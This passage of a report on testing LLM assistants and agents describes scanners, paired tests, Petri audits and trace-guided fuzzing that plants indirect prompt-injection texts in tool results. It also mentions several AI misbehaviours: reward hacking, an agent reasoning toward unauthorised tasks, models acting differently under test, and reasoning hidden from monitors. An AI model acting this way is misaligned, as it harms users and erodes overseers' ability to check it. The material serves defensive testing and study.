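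If the owner cooperates, company records are often better evidence than the assistant's replies. The permissions of the assistant's service account show which databases it can open, and vendors' invoices may reveal a component that nobody mentioned. The tester can also ask the assistant to list its tools, but should treat the answer only as a lead, because a model can leave out a tool or invent one.

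The OWASP AI Exchange suggests sending a test document through the real upload route and confirming that the retriever finds it. A harmless page about an invented product would be enough for mapping. If the assistant can describe the product, the source is connected. If it can't, the source may be disconnected, or the search may have ranked the page too low, so the tester can't rule the source out yet. It helps to record beside each entry whether someone read it in the code, observed it or guessed it.

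### Checking whether the model is still the same

Most companies rent their model through a vendor's interface, and the vendor can change the model behind it without changing the name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as model substitution, whether deliberate or accidental. A check for substitution can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a real substitution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a comparison of two collections of text. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a reference, such as a copy of the model running on its published weights, and collects several replies to each prompt. Individual replies differ even when the models are identical, because a model chooses its words partly at random. The test therefore measures whether replies from the two sources resemble each other as much as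 replies from the same source do:

D = S(reference, reference) + S(interface, interface) − 2 × S(reference, interface)

S is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match at 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. If both sources produce the same distribution of replies, D should be close to zero.

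To check whether a value of 6 could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly draw both collections from the reference and record how large D gets when there is no difference. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags the interface only if its D is larger than about 95% of those values. A tester who cannot draw more reference replies can instead mix the two collections, randomly split them again many times, and recompute D for each split.

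With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the rate at which it detects real changes) of 77.4%. The changes were watermarks, which leave a statistical pattern in the text, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantisation. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test detected every swap except those between Llama models, where its power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

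They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 11. A compressed copy or a wrongly implemented setting could also cause a flag, so this does not show that 11 providers swapped the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the researchers disclosed the connection.

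Later work suggests that checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises is harder than it seemed. Honest providers may alter the replies by changing how randomly the model picks words, penalising repetition or adding their own instructions, while a dishonest provider may send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this partial substitution. It scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain surprising. The threshold is set by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

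*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, its test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on the same configurations, never detected it in the settings compared. But under ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL*'s test detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when one provider served it and never when the developer's own platform did, a difference that a single detection rate for substitution would hide.

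*API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, which the retailer's vendor does not publish. Without an independent reference, the retailer can only compare the interface's current replies with earlier ones. That can reveal a change since the first sample, but it can't establish that the first sample came from the advertised model. The retailer should also send fixed prompts directly to the vendor's interface, because otherwise a new returns policy in the document index could look like a new model.

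Two related methods make this kind of monitoring cheap. For one of them, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter and tracked the probabilities reported for the first token of the reply. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. No provider confirmed any of these changes, so the false-alarm rate in the field is unknown. The method is also grey-box because it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned.

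*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output text alone. The researchers searched for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response. With randomness at its lowest setting, the model sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model usually tips the output towards one. The researchers took 50 samples at the start and three at each later check. Three samples are unreliable because, if the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a quarter of checks. The researchers therefore combined up to five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. In 23 days they found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints, and a provider's public changelog corroborated one, in which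 a different model had replaced the original.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently on each of 20 working days, has a 64% chance of flagging an unchanged model at least once. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service. For a security tester, an alarm is mainly a reason to repeat earlier tests, because none of these methods can show whether the change created a vulnerability.

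### How maps go wrong

The most damaging omission is probably a forgotten connector, a link to a data source or tool that someone added for a good reason and never wrote down. Suppose the retailer's marketing team connected product reviews to the document search last year so that the assistant could answer questions about shoe sizes. The first map lists only staff as a source of text for document search, but anyone can write a review, so a tester who relies on the map will put effort in the wrong place. Document search should have the same testing priority as the order look-up and the email tool, because a stranger's text can reach a prompt that also contains a customer's order.

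Errors from outdated documents are harder to notice because the map looks complete. A diagram may show a filter that engineers switched off during an outage, or a test copy of the system may have narrower permissions than the live one. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also recommends confirming that each control works in normal use before attacking it. If the "staff only" label has never blocked anyone, a tester who gets past it learns little about the attack.

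The map can also become wrong during the inspection, and it can still look correct if it records only the model's name. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. They also cite three incidents that year in which xAI's Grok ran on X with altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates.

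Each test result therefore needs a date, the model version and a copy of the instructions in force. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists changed instructions, updated model parameters and new or modified security measures among the reasons to test again. The retailer can track changes to instructions and security measures in its own change log, but to learn of parameter updates it depends on the vendor's announcements and on statistical tests that sometimes miss them.

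## Testing from inputs and outputs alone

A black-box test needs an input and a rule for deciding whether the output counts as a failure. Testers of conventional software can often compare the output with the one correct answer. Ma and colleagues point out that this does not work for language models, because many different replies to the same question can be right. Published methods of black-box inspection differ mainly in how they choose inputs and how they recognise failures without a correct answer for comparison.

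The rule is easiest to write when a failure has an effect outside the conversation. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to check for such effects where they occur, which usually works better than searching the model's reply for them. If an email with a customer's order details reaches an address that the tester owns and the account does not list, the tester does not need to interpret the assistant's wording. The guide also recommends sending tests through the interface that the live system uses. A tester who queried the retailer's model directly would bypass the output filter and might report a flaw that no customer could exploit.

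### Why one run proves little

Because a model's replies vary, the same message can get a safe reply now and a leak an hour later. Suppose a failure occurs with probability p each time the tester runs a test. One run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a support assistant emails order details to the wrong address in 2% of runs, a tester has only about a 33% chance of seeing the problem in 20 runs, and might well move on to the next item after 20 clean results. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

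| Failure rate per run | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 20 runs | In 150 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 14% | 2,995 |

If a failure has a small probability p of occurring on each run, a tester needs roughly 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester does not know p in advance, so the number of runs depends on how rare a failure has to be before the owner stops caring about it. An occasional rude reply may not be worth the 300 runs needed to find a one-in-a-hundred failure. A flaw that exposes any customer's purchases could matter even at one in a thousand, because an attacker can easily keep trying. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but serious outcomes because testers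 seldom observe them, and it asks testers to report how often a failure occurred instead of a single pass or fail.

The formula only holds if the runs are independent, and a pipeline can easily make them dependent. If the support assistant's memory stores a note that this customer asked for someone else's order, the assistant may be more cautious in all of the next 19 runs than in the first. Using a new test account or clearing the memory before each run would avoid this. Repetition also tests only one input under one set of conditions, so 150 clean runs of one message are weak evidence about a message with different wording.

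### Scanners with a library of tests

A scanner sends a large set of prepared inputs to a system and checks the replies automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted scanners.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0 of garak, which has more than 190 probes. A probe is a set of inputs designed to produce one kind of failure, such as prompt injection, data leakage or harmful content. Each probe has a primary detector, and sometimes others, to check every reply for that failure. A generator connects garak to its target, which may be a bare model or a complete application with tools and filters. Testers can also have garak paraphrase or translate the inputs first. Some probes are adaptive, but most of garak's value comes from running the same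 large collection of known tests on any system.

At the end of a run, garak prints a row for each combination of probe and detector, showing how many of the replies were acceptable. It marks the row as a failure if any reply was unacceptable. By default it collects five replies to each prompt. If a prompt causes a failure 2% of the time, five replies will reveal it about 10% of the time. The chance of finding a flaw is higher when several prompts in a probe expose it, but a tester worried about rare failures should still collect more replies per prompt.

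A scan for well-known weaknesses takes little effort, and the retailer can repeat it whenever the vendor updates the model. It will probably miss flaws that depend on the retailer's own rules, such as the rule that order details go only to the address on the account, because no general library tests for them. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends adapting the inputs to the system, and the detectors too if a failure could trigger an action. A detector that checks only the reply will miss an email that the assistant sent without mentioning it.

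Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four scanners (garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard) on four models. They sent about 5,000 prompts and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. At the time, garak had the widest range of attacks and the highest success rates, but it relied mainly on matching strings in the replies, and its detectors got up to 37% of successful attacks wrong. PyRIT used a language model to judge the replies and made the fewest errors. Giskard generated requirements and tests from a description of the target system, which would help with the retailer's particular rules. CyberSecEval concentrated on insecure code, so it would be of little use for this assistant. All four tools have changed since 2024, so these rankings may no longer hold.

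The weakness in the detectors lasted longer. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against three models. Garak's own detectors, most of which follow fixed rules, and a language-model judge then scored the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. The paper used another model as the reference, which matched a human's labels on 93% of a sample of 200. In the 22 categories, garak's detectors agreed with this reference 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%.

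Replacing every detector with a language model would still be a mistake. Garak's own detectors were more accurate in four of the categories. In one of these, data leakage, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the judge. Overall accuracy peaked when Erez and colleagues replaced 17 detectors, then fell slightly as they replaced the rest. Searching for an exact string is a sensible way to look for a leaked order number, though it works poorly for deciding whether a long reply gave harmful advice. According to Erez and colleagues, the choice of judge could change a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

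The two comparisons share two authors, and both teams work at Fujitsu Research, so the studies are independent of the scanners' makers but not of each other. Both recommend that testers read the model's replies as well as the scan's score. A failure rate of 30% might mean that the model often failed or that the detector often misjudged its replies.

### Paired tests

A paired test gets round the lack of a correct answer by comparing two outputs with each other. The tester changes one detail of an input that should not matter and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define the expected relationship as an implication:

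Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should mean the same thing. If Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not, the test has found a possible fault.

Rₒ can also require the outputs to differ, which is often more useful for security. For example, the tester could use the account that placed an order to ask for its details, then send the same message from another account. The assistant should give the details only to the first account. If it gives them to both, it has broken a security rule. If it refuses both, the look-up probably isn't working, and the tester has learned nothing about access.

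Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old. The outputs violated the expected relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The false alarms came mostly from the automatic rewriting, which sometimes changed an input too much. In one case it misspelled "capital" so badly that the question no longer made sense.

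They had chosen questions with known answers, so they could also count the wrong answers that the paired tests missed. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the pair still passed in about 27% and failed in the other 10%. The paired tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers, probably because the model tended to make the same mistake twice. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was correct but the pair failed, which suggests a fault in the reply to the altered input that checking the original answer against the known one would not have revealed.

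A consistent security flaw would pass in the same way. If the assistant emails order details to any address a customer gives, however the customer phrases the request, paraphrasing won't reveal the flaw. The tester also needs an outside standard. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method called LEST that takes this standard from the developer's documentation. The developer's claims about a model's safety determine which prompts count as tests and whether the model should refuse them. The retailer's security policy could serve the same purpose if someone had written down the implicit rules.

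Most research on paired tests concerns models, but *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to whole document workflows from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The researchers uploaded the same content as plain text, Markdown and two common structured data formats, JSON and CSV, and compared the decisions. In 41% of cases at least one format led to a different decision. On one set of health-related records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV. The models behind these workflows, such as GPT-4o, are old, and current ones may do better.

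Some of that 41% must be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers set the models' randomness to its lowest level and ran each test three times, yet the decisions still varied. In 45% of cases, the three runs agreed in one format but not in another. The errors were concentrated in CSV files, which chance variation does not explain, so the format clearly had some effect, but the study's headline figure probably overstates it. Paired tests on language models generally have this problem, so a difference between two single runs is a reason to repeat both versions and compare how often each one fails.

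Comparing only the totals can hide changes in individual cases. Anthropic's workflow changed its decision on 16% of a set of medical questions when the files were in JSON instead of Markdown. Its accuracy was still similar, at 57% with JSON and 55% with Markdown, because the errors in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. Similarly, if the support assistant wrongly disclosed ten orders when customers typed their requests and ten different orders when they attached a file, the totals would not show the effect of the attachment.

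A failed pair also doesn't identify the cause of the failure. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), from the same research group as Cho and colleagues' study, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failing test points to a place in the code. In a document workflow, the file reader may have scrambled the table before the model received it, or the model may have misread an intact table. Testers have to look inside the pipeline to tell which happened.

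### Auditing agents

An auditing agent writes its inputs during the conversation, so it can respond to the target's last reply. Petri is a widely used example. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that other organisations would see Petri's results as neutral. The transfer coincided with the release of Petri 3.0 in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

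Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an audit that starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. A person writes the seed or chooses one of more than 170 that come with the tool. The auditor, a language model, reads the seed, invents a user and drafts the standing instructions for the target, the model under test. It then talks to the target for up to 30 turns. The auditor can simulate the results of any tools the target calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else if the target resists.

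When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions. One measures whether the target did anything concretely dangerous, and another whether it seemed aware of the test. The judge must cite particular messages to justify each score, so a person doesn't have to read everything. For the support assistant, a seed might describe a customer who keeps asking, over several messages, for help with someone else's order.

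Petri can find failures that emerge only in a long conversation. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a system's resistance to single messages does not predict how it will behave after many turns. Petri also takes much less preparation than writing a library of complete test conversations.

Petri's simulated tools are a serious limitation for security work. If the auditor makes up the result of an order look-up, the retailer's real look-up code never runs. The audit could show that the model will pass on a request for a stranger's order, but not whether the code would reject it. Anthropic describes Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0 that runs tests with a deployed model's real instructions and surrounding software. Dish should reduce this limitation, but a tester would still have to confirm any finding on the retailer's own system.

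Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make this less likely and added 70 new scenarios. Dish's main purpose is also to make tests more realistic. The current version of Petri includes a filter for unrealistic messages from the auditor, but it is off by default.

A high Petri score shows that the auditor found a failure, but it is weak evidence of how often customers would encounter one, because the auditor searches for failures and can rewind to try again. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched off rewinding to simplify its measurements. Meridian Labs recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for measuring how often a single behaviour occurs.

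The results also depend heavily on the information the auditor has. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They paired two auditors with two targets and ran 20 audits of each pair under each condition. In some audits the auditor received no extra material, while in others it could browse a real codebase for inspiration or read records of how the target had behaved on a related test.

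Access to the codebase reduced the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs already had scores close to the minimum. Access to the target's past behaviour raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Slater and colleagues then gave the auditors only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test, and this produced most of the same increase. The auditors apparently benefited more from a good description of the failure than from evidence about the particular model. The increase disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy.

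The targets were the same throughout, so a score of 1.3 from one configuration would not have been good evidence that a target was safe. One auditor also refused so many of the harmful-compliance tests that the researchers excluded its results for that behaviour. Testers should count such refusals separately, because otherwise an audit that never took place can look like a target that behaved well. The researchers also replaced their first choice of judge because it refused too often, and the three judges on their final panel agreed with each other only moderately.

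*AuditBench* (2026) directly tested how much Petri's transcripts help an investigator find a planted flaw. This question comes up again in the comparison of what different testers knew.

### A query-only audit with planted flaws

An auditing agent can also inspect a model that returns numbers. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) reports a blinded test of this. Each model took 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age and blood pressure, and returned the log-odds of one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it does not.

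Liu and Yang trained four types of model for each outcome on data from a large stroke trial, which gave them eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding an error, δ, to its predictions:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

In one copy, the error subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds for a subgroup of patients, which divided their predicted odds by about 2.7. In another, it reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that the factor appeared to protect the patient. In the last copy, the predicted risk jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke. The researchers mixed the 24 flawed models with the eight clean ones under random labels.

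OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. Its only tool let it run calculations and get the model's predictions for any patients it made up. Liu and Yang prompted it to describe the model and list its problems. They described the three kinds of problem in the prompt but did not mention that anyone had planted them. They finalised the judging rules before the first run and used a program to apply them. They kept a record of every tool call and found no attempts to look inside the model in these query-only audits.

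| Planted flaw | Runs that found it | Models in which all three runs found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 7 of 8 |
| Arbitrary jump in risk | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 (96%) | 23 of 24 |

The three runs on each model always agreed about the planted flaw, so the study effectively contains 24 independent tests, not 72. Allowing for this, Liu and Yang put the detection rate between 80% and 99%. The only flaw missed was the smallest reversal, and repeating the test did not help because all three runs missed it.

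GPT-6 Astra also reported far more problems than the researchers had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed, while Liu and Yang had expected 10% or less. That figure overstates how bad the reports were, because most of the failed ones described something really in the model but smaller than the researchers' threshold, typically a small step in a type of model whose predictions always move in steps. The program found no sign of the reported problem in 15% of the checkable reports. Liu and Yang made this finer classification after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the original rule.

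The clean models are a better guide to false alarms. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them. When it audited a flawed model successfully, it almost always listed the planted flaw first, but the first item on a clean model's list usually failed the check. An owner therefore could not tell from a list's length or order whether the model had a serious flaw. Each item is easy to test with further queries, though, and Liu and Yang suggest having a program do this before a person reads the list.

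A script that the researchers wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. This perfect score is not surprising, because they designed the script for these kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors and used nearly the same measures in the script and the check. Still, the result suggests that a tester who knows what kind of flaw to expect may not need a language model to look for it. GPT-6 Astra was also told what kinds of problem to expect, and the study does not show how well it would do without that help.

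Liu and Yang also loaded the weights of two neural networks into the tool and asked GPT-6 Astra to describe each network with a simpler formula. The formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, slightly more than the 94.7% achieved when the model could only send queries. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison does not show whether access to the weights would have helped to find one.

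The 96% detection rate should not be assumed to apply to language pipelines. A clinical model has 25 well-defined inputs, gives the same output every time and can score a whole array of invented patients in one call. The support assistant accepts any text, varies its replies, remembers earlier conversations and may cause harm through an email that its reply doesn't mention. The planted flaws were also large. The smallest subgroup contained 6% of the patients, so a reasonable sample would include many of them. A flaw in the assistant might depend on one courier's note attached to a particular order.

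The working method carries over better. The retailer could build test copies of its assistant, remove the account check from some of them, and see whether an auditing agent can identify the altered copies. It could require a program to confirm each report, for example by checking whether the order details actually reached the wrong inbox. Some parts of a pipeline also resemble the kind of model that Liu and Yang studied. If the output filter gives every draft a numerical score and the tester can query it separately, an agent could look for sudden jumps or reversals in that score in much the same way.

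## Recording what happens between input and output

Traces let a tester see actions that the support assistant leaves out of its replies, such as sending an email to an inbox the tester does not own. They can also guide the search for flaws by showing which test inputs made the system do something new. In March 2026, two research teams published tools that use traces this way, and one team measured how much the traces helped.

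### A trace of one conversation

Suppose a tester logs in to the retailer's assistant with a test account, asks when an order will arrive and requests a confirmation by email. The assistant replies that the order will arrive on Thursday and that the confirmation is on its way. The date is right. The tester's inbox stays empty, but emails are sometimes slow, so the tester might well move on. An invented trace of the same conversation looks like this:

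| Step | Component | What it received | What it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document search | A query about delivery times | A public page on deliveries and a "staff only" page on compensation for late parcels |
| 2 | Order look-up | The customer's order number | The order record, including a courier's note that gives a depot's email address |
| 3 | Email tool | The depot's address, with the customer's name, home address and purchases | "Sent" |
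| 4 | Output filter | The draft reply to the customer | "Passed" |

The assistant broke two of the retailer's security rules, but neither violation is visible in its reply. It sent order details to an address that is not on the account, and its search returned a staff-only page during a customer's conversation. The model did not use that page this time, but it might if another customer asked about compensation. Nobody attacked the system here. The model apparently mistook the depot's address for the customer's, but anyone who can write courier's notes might exploit the same mistake.

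The trace does not show why the model chose that address, or how often it would do so again. "Sent" is only the status the email tool reported. No filter step appears before the email, which could mean that the filter never checks emails or that the recorder doesn't log its checks. To tell which, the tester has to know what the recorder covers. One way to find out is to run a few harmless conversations that together use every component, and check whether each component leaves an entry.

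Recording tool calls takes little work. For VeriGrey, Zhang and colleagues put a wrapper around each of an agent's tools. The wrapper records the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and returns the result unchanged. In Python this takes one extra line per tool, once the tester has found where the program calls its tools. *ChainFuzzer* describes a fuller record that includes the model's written reasoning, the value each tool returned, and whether the call succeeded, failed or timed out. In both cases ordinary code, rather than the model, does the recording.

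### What each signal can tell a tester

Tool calls are usually the most useful signal for security because they turn the model's text into actions. The arguments matter as much as the tool's name, since a record containing only "email tool called" would fit both a correct run of the support assistant and the faulty one above. Failed calls are also useful. If the look-up code rejects a request for a stranger's order, the trace shows that the model passed the request on, even if the customer sees only an apology.

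A record of the retrieved passages shows which company text the model was given, but it cannot show that the model used a particular passage. Tracing an output to one document takes further tests.

Coding agents produce similar records, in which each step pairs an action, such as editing a file, with the result the agent received. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites research that used these records to expose solutions that passed their tests despite a flawed process. It also cites a finding that longer and more variable records are often associated with failure. A tester with too many records to read could reasonably start with the long ones.

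Token probabilities show how close the model came to a different choice. Suppose that, at the point where the assistant either starts an email or continues its reply, the model gives the email a probability of 2%. A black-box tester would probably need dozens of runs to see that email once, whereas the probability is visible in a single run. The comparison is less favourable when the model reasons in writing before it acts, because the probability then depends on what it has just written. The overall rate is an average over every piece of reasoning, r, that the model might have produced:

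P(email) = Σ P(r) × P(email | r)

One run gives the tester P(email | r), the probability of the email given a line of reasoning r, for only one r. If one line of reasoning in fifty leads almost certainly to the email and the others almost never do, the overall rate is about 2%, but most single runs will show a probability near zero. If the vendor sets randomness to its lowest, the model takes the most likely token every time, so an option with a probability of 2% would not normally occur. Many vendors do not return these probabilities.

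Visible reasoning can reveal what the model was trying to do, including when it failed. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In two runs, the agent noted in its reasoning that it needed to complete a task the user had never authorised, but then failed to carry it out. A tester who checked only for damage would have recorded two safe runs. The agent completed the task in a later run.

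*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, called reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read it for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better-trained base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training gives models more control over what they write. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that, in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are also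 weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Written reasoning is therefore a good source of leads in a security test, but an action's absence from the reasoning is poor evidence that it didn't happen. For example, the tester should look for a call that sends an email whether or not the reasoning mentions sending one.

### Feedback-guided testing in ordinary software

For years, software testers have used records of a program's internal steps to guide their searches. *SeedSmith* (2026) describes the usual procedure for fuzzing. The fuzzer starts with a collection of sample inputs, picks one, alters it and runs the program on it. If the altered input triggers new behaviour, for example by reaching code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection to alter again later. Otherwise the fuzzer usually discards it.

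For example, a program might open a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed signature, and check those bytes one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess at all four succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With feedback, the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, because the program moves on to the next check. It then keeps that input and tries values for the second byte. Guessing one byte at a time in this way takes about 4 × 256, or 1,024, attempts on average.

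Fuzzers also have to divide their effort among saved inputs. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), which compares automated research with fuzz testing, explains that the fuzzers AFL and AFL++ still alter inputs at random but use the history of earlier runs to allocate further attempts. Directed fuzzers start with a suspicious place in the code and favour inputs whose traces come closer to it.

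The feedback doesn't have to come from the program's code. *TraceLib* (2026) explores fuzzing web applications with a record of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A tester can observe these calls from outside the program, whatever language it uses. The feedback must change when the program's behaviour changes in a way that matters.

### Why code coverage is a poor guide for agents

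Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, meets this requirement in most ordinary software, because different behaviour usually comes from running different code. Zhang and colleagues argue that this connection is much weaker in an agent, whose behaviour comes mainly from the model. The support assistant runs the same code whether it emails a customer or a stranger. Once a few ordinary conversations have used every tool, a fuzzer guided by coverage would find almost no new code and would discard nearly every later input, including ones that had come close to exposing a serious flaw.

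*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists other things that conventional coverage misses, including the order in which an agent chooses tools, its use of memory and its progress through a long task. It finds that practitioners have no widely accepted standard for deciding when they have tested an agent enough, so they rely on their own judgement in each project.

Coverage is still worth measuring for the code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined ten agents and the parts of their code that depend on the model. In eight of them, the existing tests ran a smaller share of the lines in those parts than in the project as a whole. The existing tests also had limited success in catching faults that the researchers planted there. For the retailer, low coverage of the order look-up would be a good reason to write more tests for it, though even high coverage would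 provide little information about where the model sends emails.

Tool calls are a better signal, but the tester must still decide what counts as new. If the record contains only tool names, an email to a stranger looks the same as an email to the customer. If it also contains every argument, a small change in an email's wording makes a run look new, and the fuzzer may keep almost every input. VeriGrey's wrapper records both names and arguments. Zhang and colleagues do not report how a less or more detailed record would change the results.

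VeriGrey tests single sessions, but some flaws depend on what happened in an earlier conversation. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) extends feedback-guided testing to an agent's stored memory. Its tool, U-Fuzz, copies the memory an agent has built up through ordinary use, leaving the original unchanged. It then varies either the next question or the copy and keeps the variants that prove useful.

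### What VeriGrey measured

VeriGrey tests AI agents for vulnerability to indirect prompt injection. It starts with a set of texts, each meant to make an agent do something its user never requested. It places one of them in a tool result, runs the agent on an ordinary task and records the sequence of tool calls. If a program confirms that the unauthorised action took place, VeriGrey saves the text as a finding. Otherwise, it keeps the text for further variation only if the sequence of calls is new. It allots the text one variation for triggering a tool that no earlier text had triggered, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new sequence overall. A language model writes the variations, with access to a record of which tools the previous version triggered.

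Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a black-box fuzzer on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an office email and calendar system, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 unauthorised goals for each. Each method could run the agent up to 100 times per user task, which is 11 or 12 runs per goal. The score is the percentage of goals that the agent completed at least once.

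| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in points | Gain on hard goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 | 22.6 |

VeriGrey did better with all three models and at every level of difficulty, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gain is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues ran only one campaign for each combination of task, method and model, so there is no way to tell from the figures how much the results would vary between runs. Many of the goals also recur across tasks in the same simulated workplace, so the 97 tasks are less varied than their number might suggest.

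Each model both ran the agent and wrote the test texts, so the small gain with Gemini 2.5 Flash could mean that its agent was hard to mislead, that it wrote poor tests, or both. Qwen3 had less room for improvement because the baseline had already reached every goal in the messaging environment. The scoring also gives a goal that the agent completed once in the whole campaign the same weight as one it completed many times.

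### How much the traces contributed

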